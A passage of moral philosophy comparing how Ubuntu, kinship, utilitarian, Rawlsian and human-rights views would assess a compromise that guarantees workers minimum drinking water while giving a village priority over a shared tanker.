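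Wiredu's reading of Ubuntu easily fits the equal protection. If Molefe interprets him correctly, though, custom may be used only to break ties, so a weight of 2 would be too high. Metz could accept both the protection and the priority, but he might want a higher limit, and he would have to agree that a villager's moderate interests never come before a worker's drinking water. Molefe's account of dignity supports the protection, and his account of personhood supports the priority. Appiah's account of kinship explains only the priority, so its defenders would need another reason to send the workers anything. Someone who thinks that only members count would reject the compromise because it gives the workers any water.

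Godwin would reject it too, because he would not let the village's gain count double. A utilitarian who accepts indirect justification might agree to it, if villages look after their tankers better when they get something extra for doing so. Wareham's argument supports a similar conclusion, since it allows partial practices justified by impartial reasons. People behind the veil would probably like the guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people supported "hybrid" principles that combine a minimum for everyone with some maximising, although those principles included no priority for one's own. Believers in human rights could accept the compromise most easily, provided they think people have a right to water and not merely a right to be left alone.

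Gabriel would not mind that these people have different reasons, because he is looking for principles that people can share without sharing a moral theory. But the difference would matter if the tanker needed no maintenance, because the utilitarian would then lose her reason for letting the village keep the extra water, while Metz would still have his.
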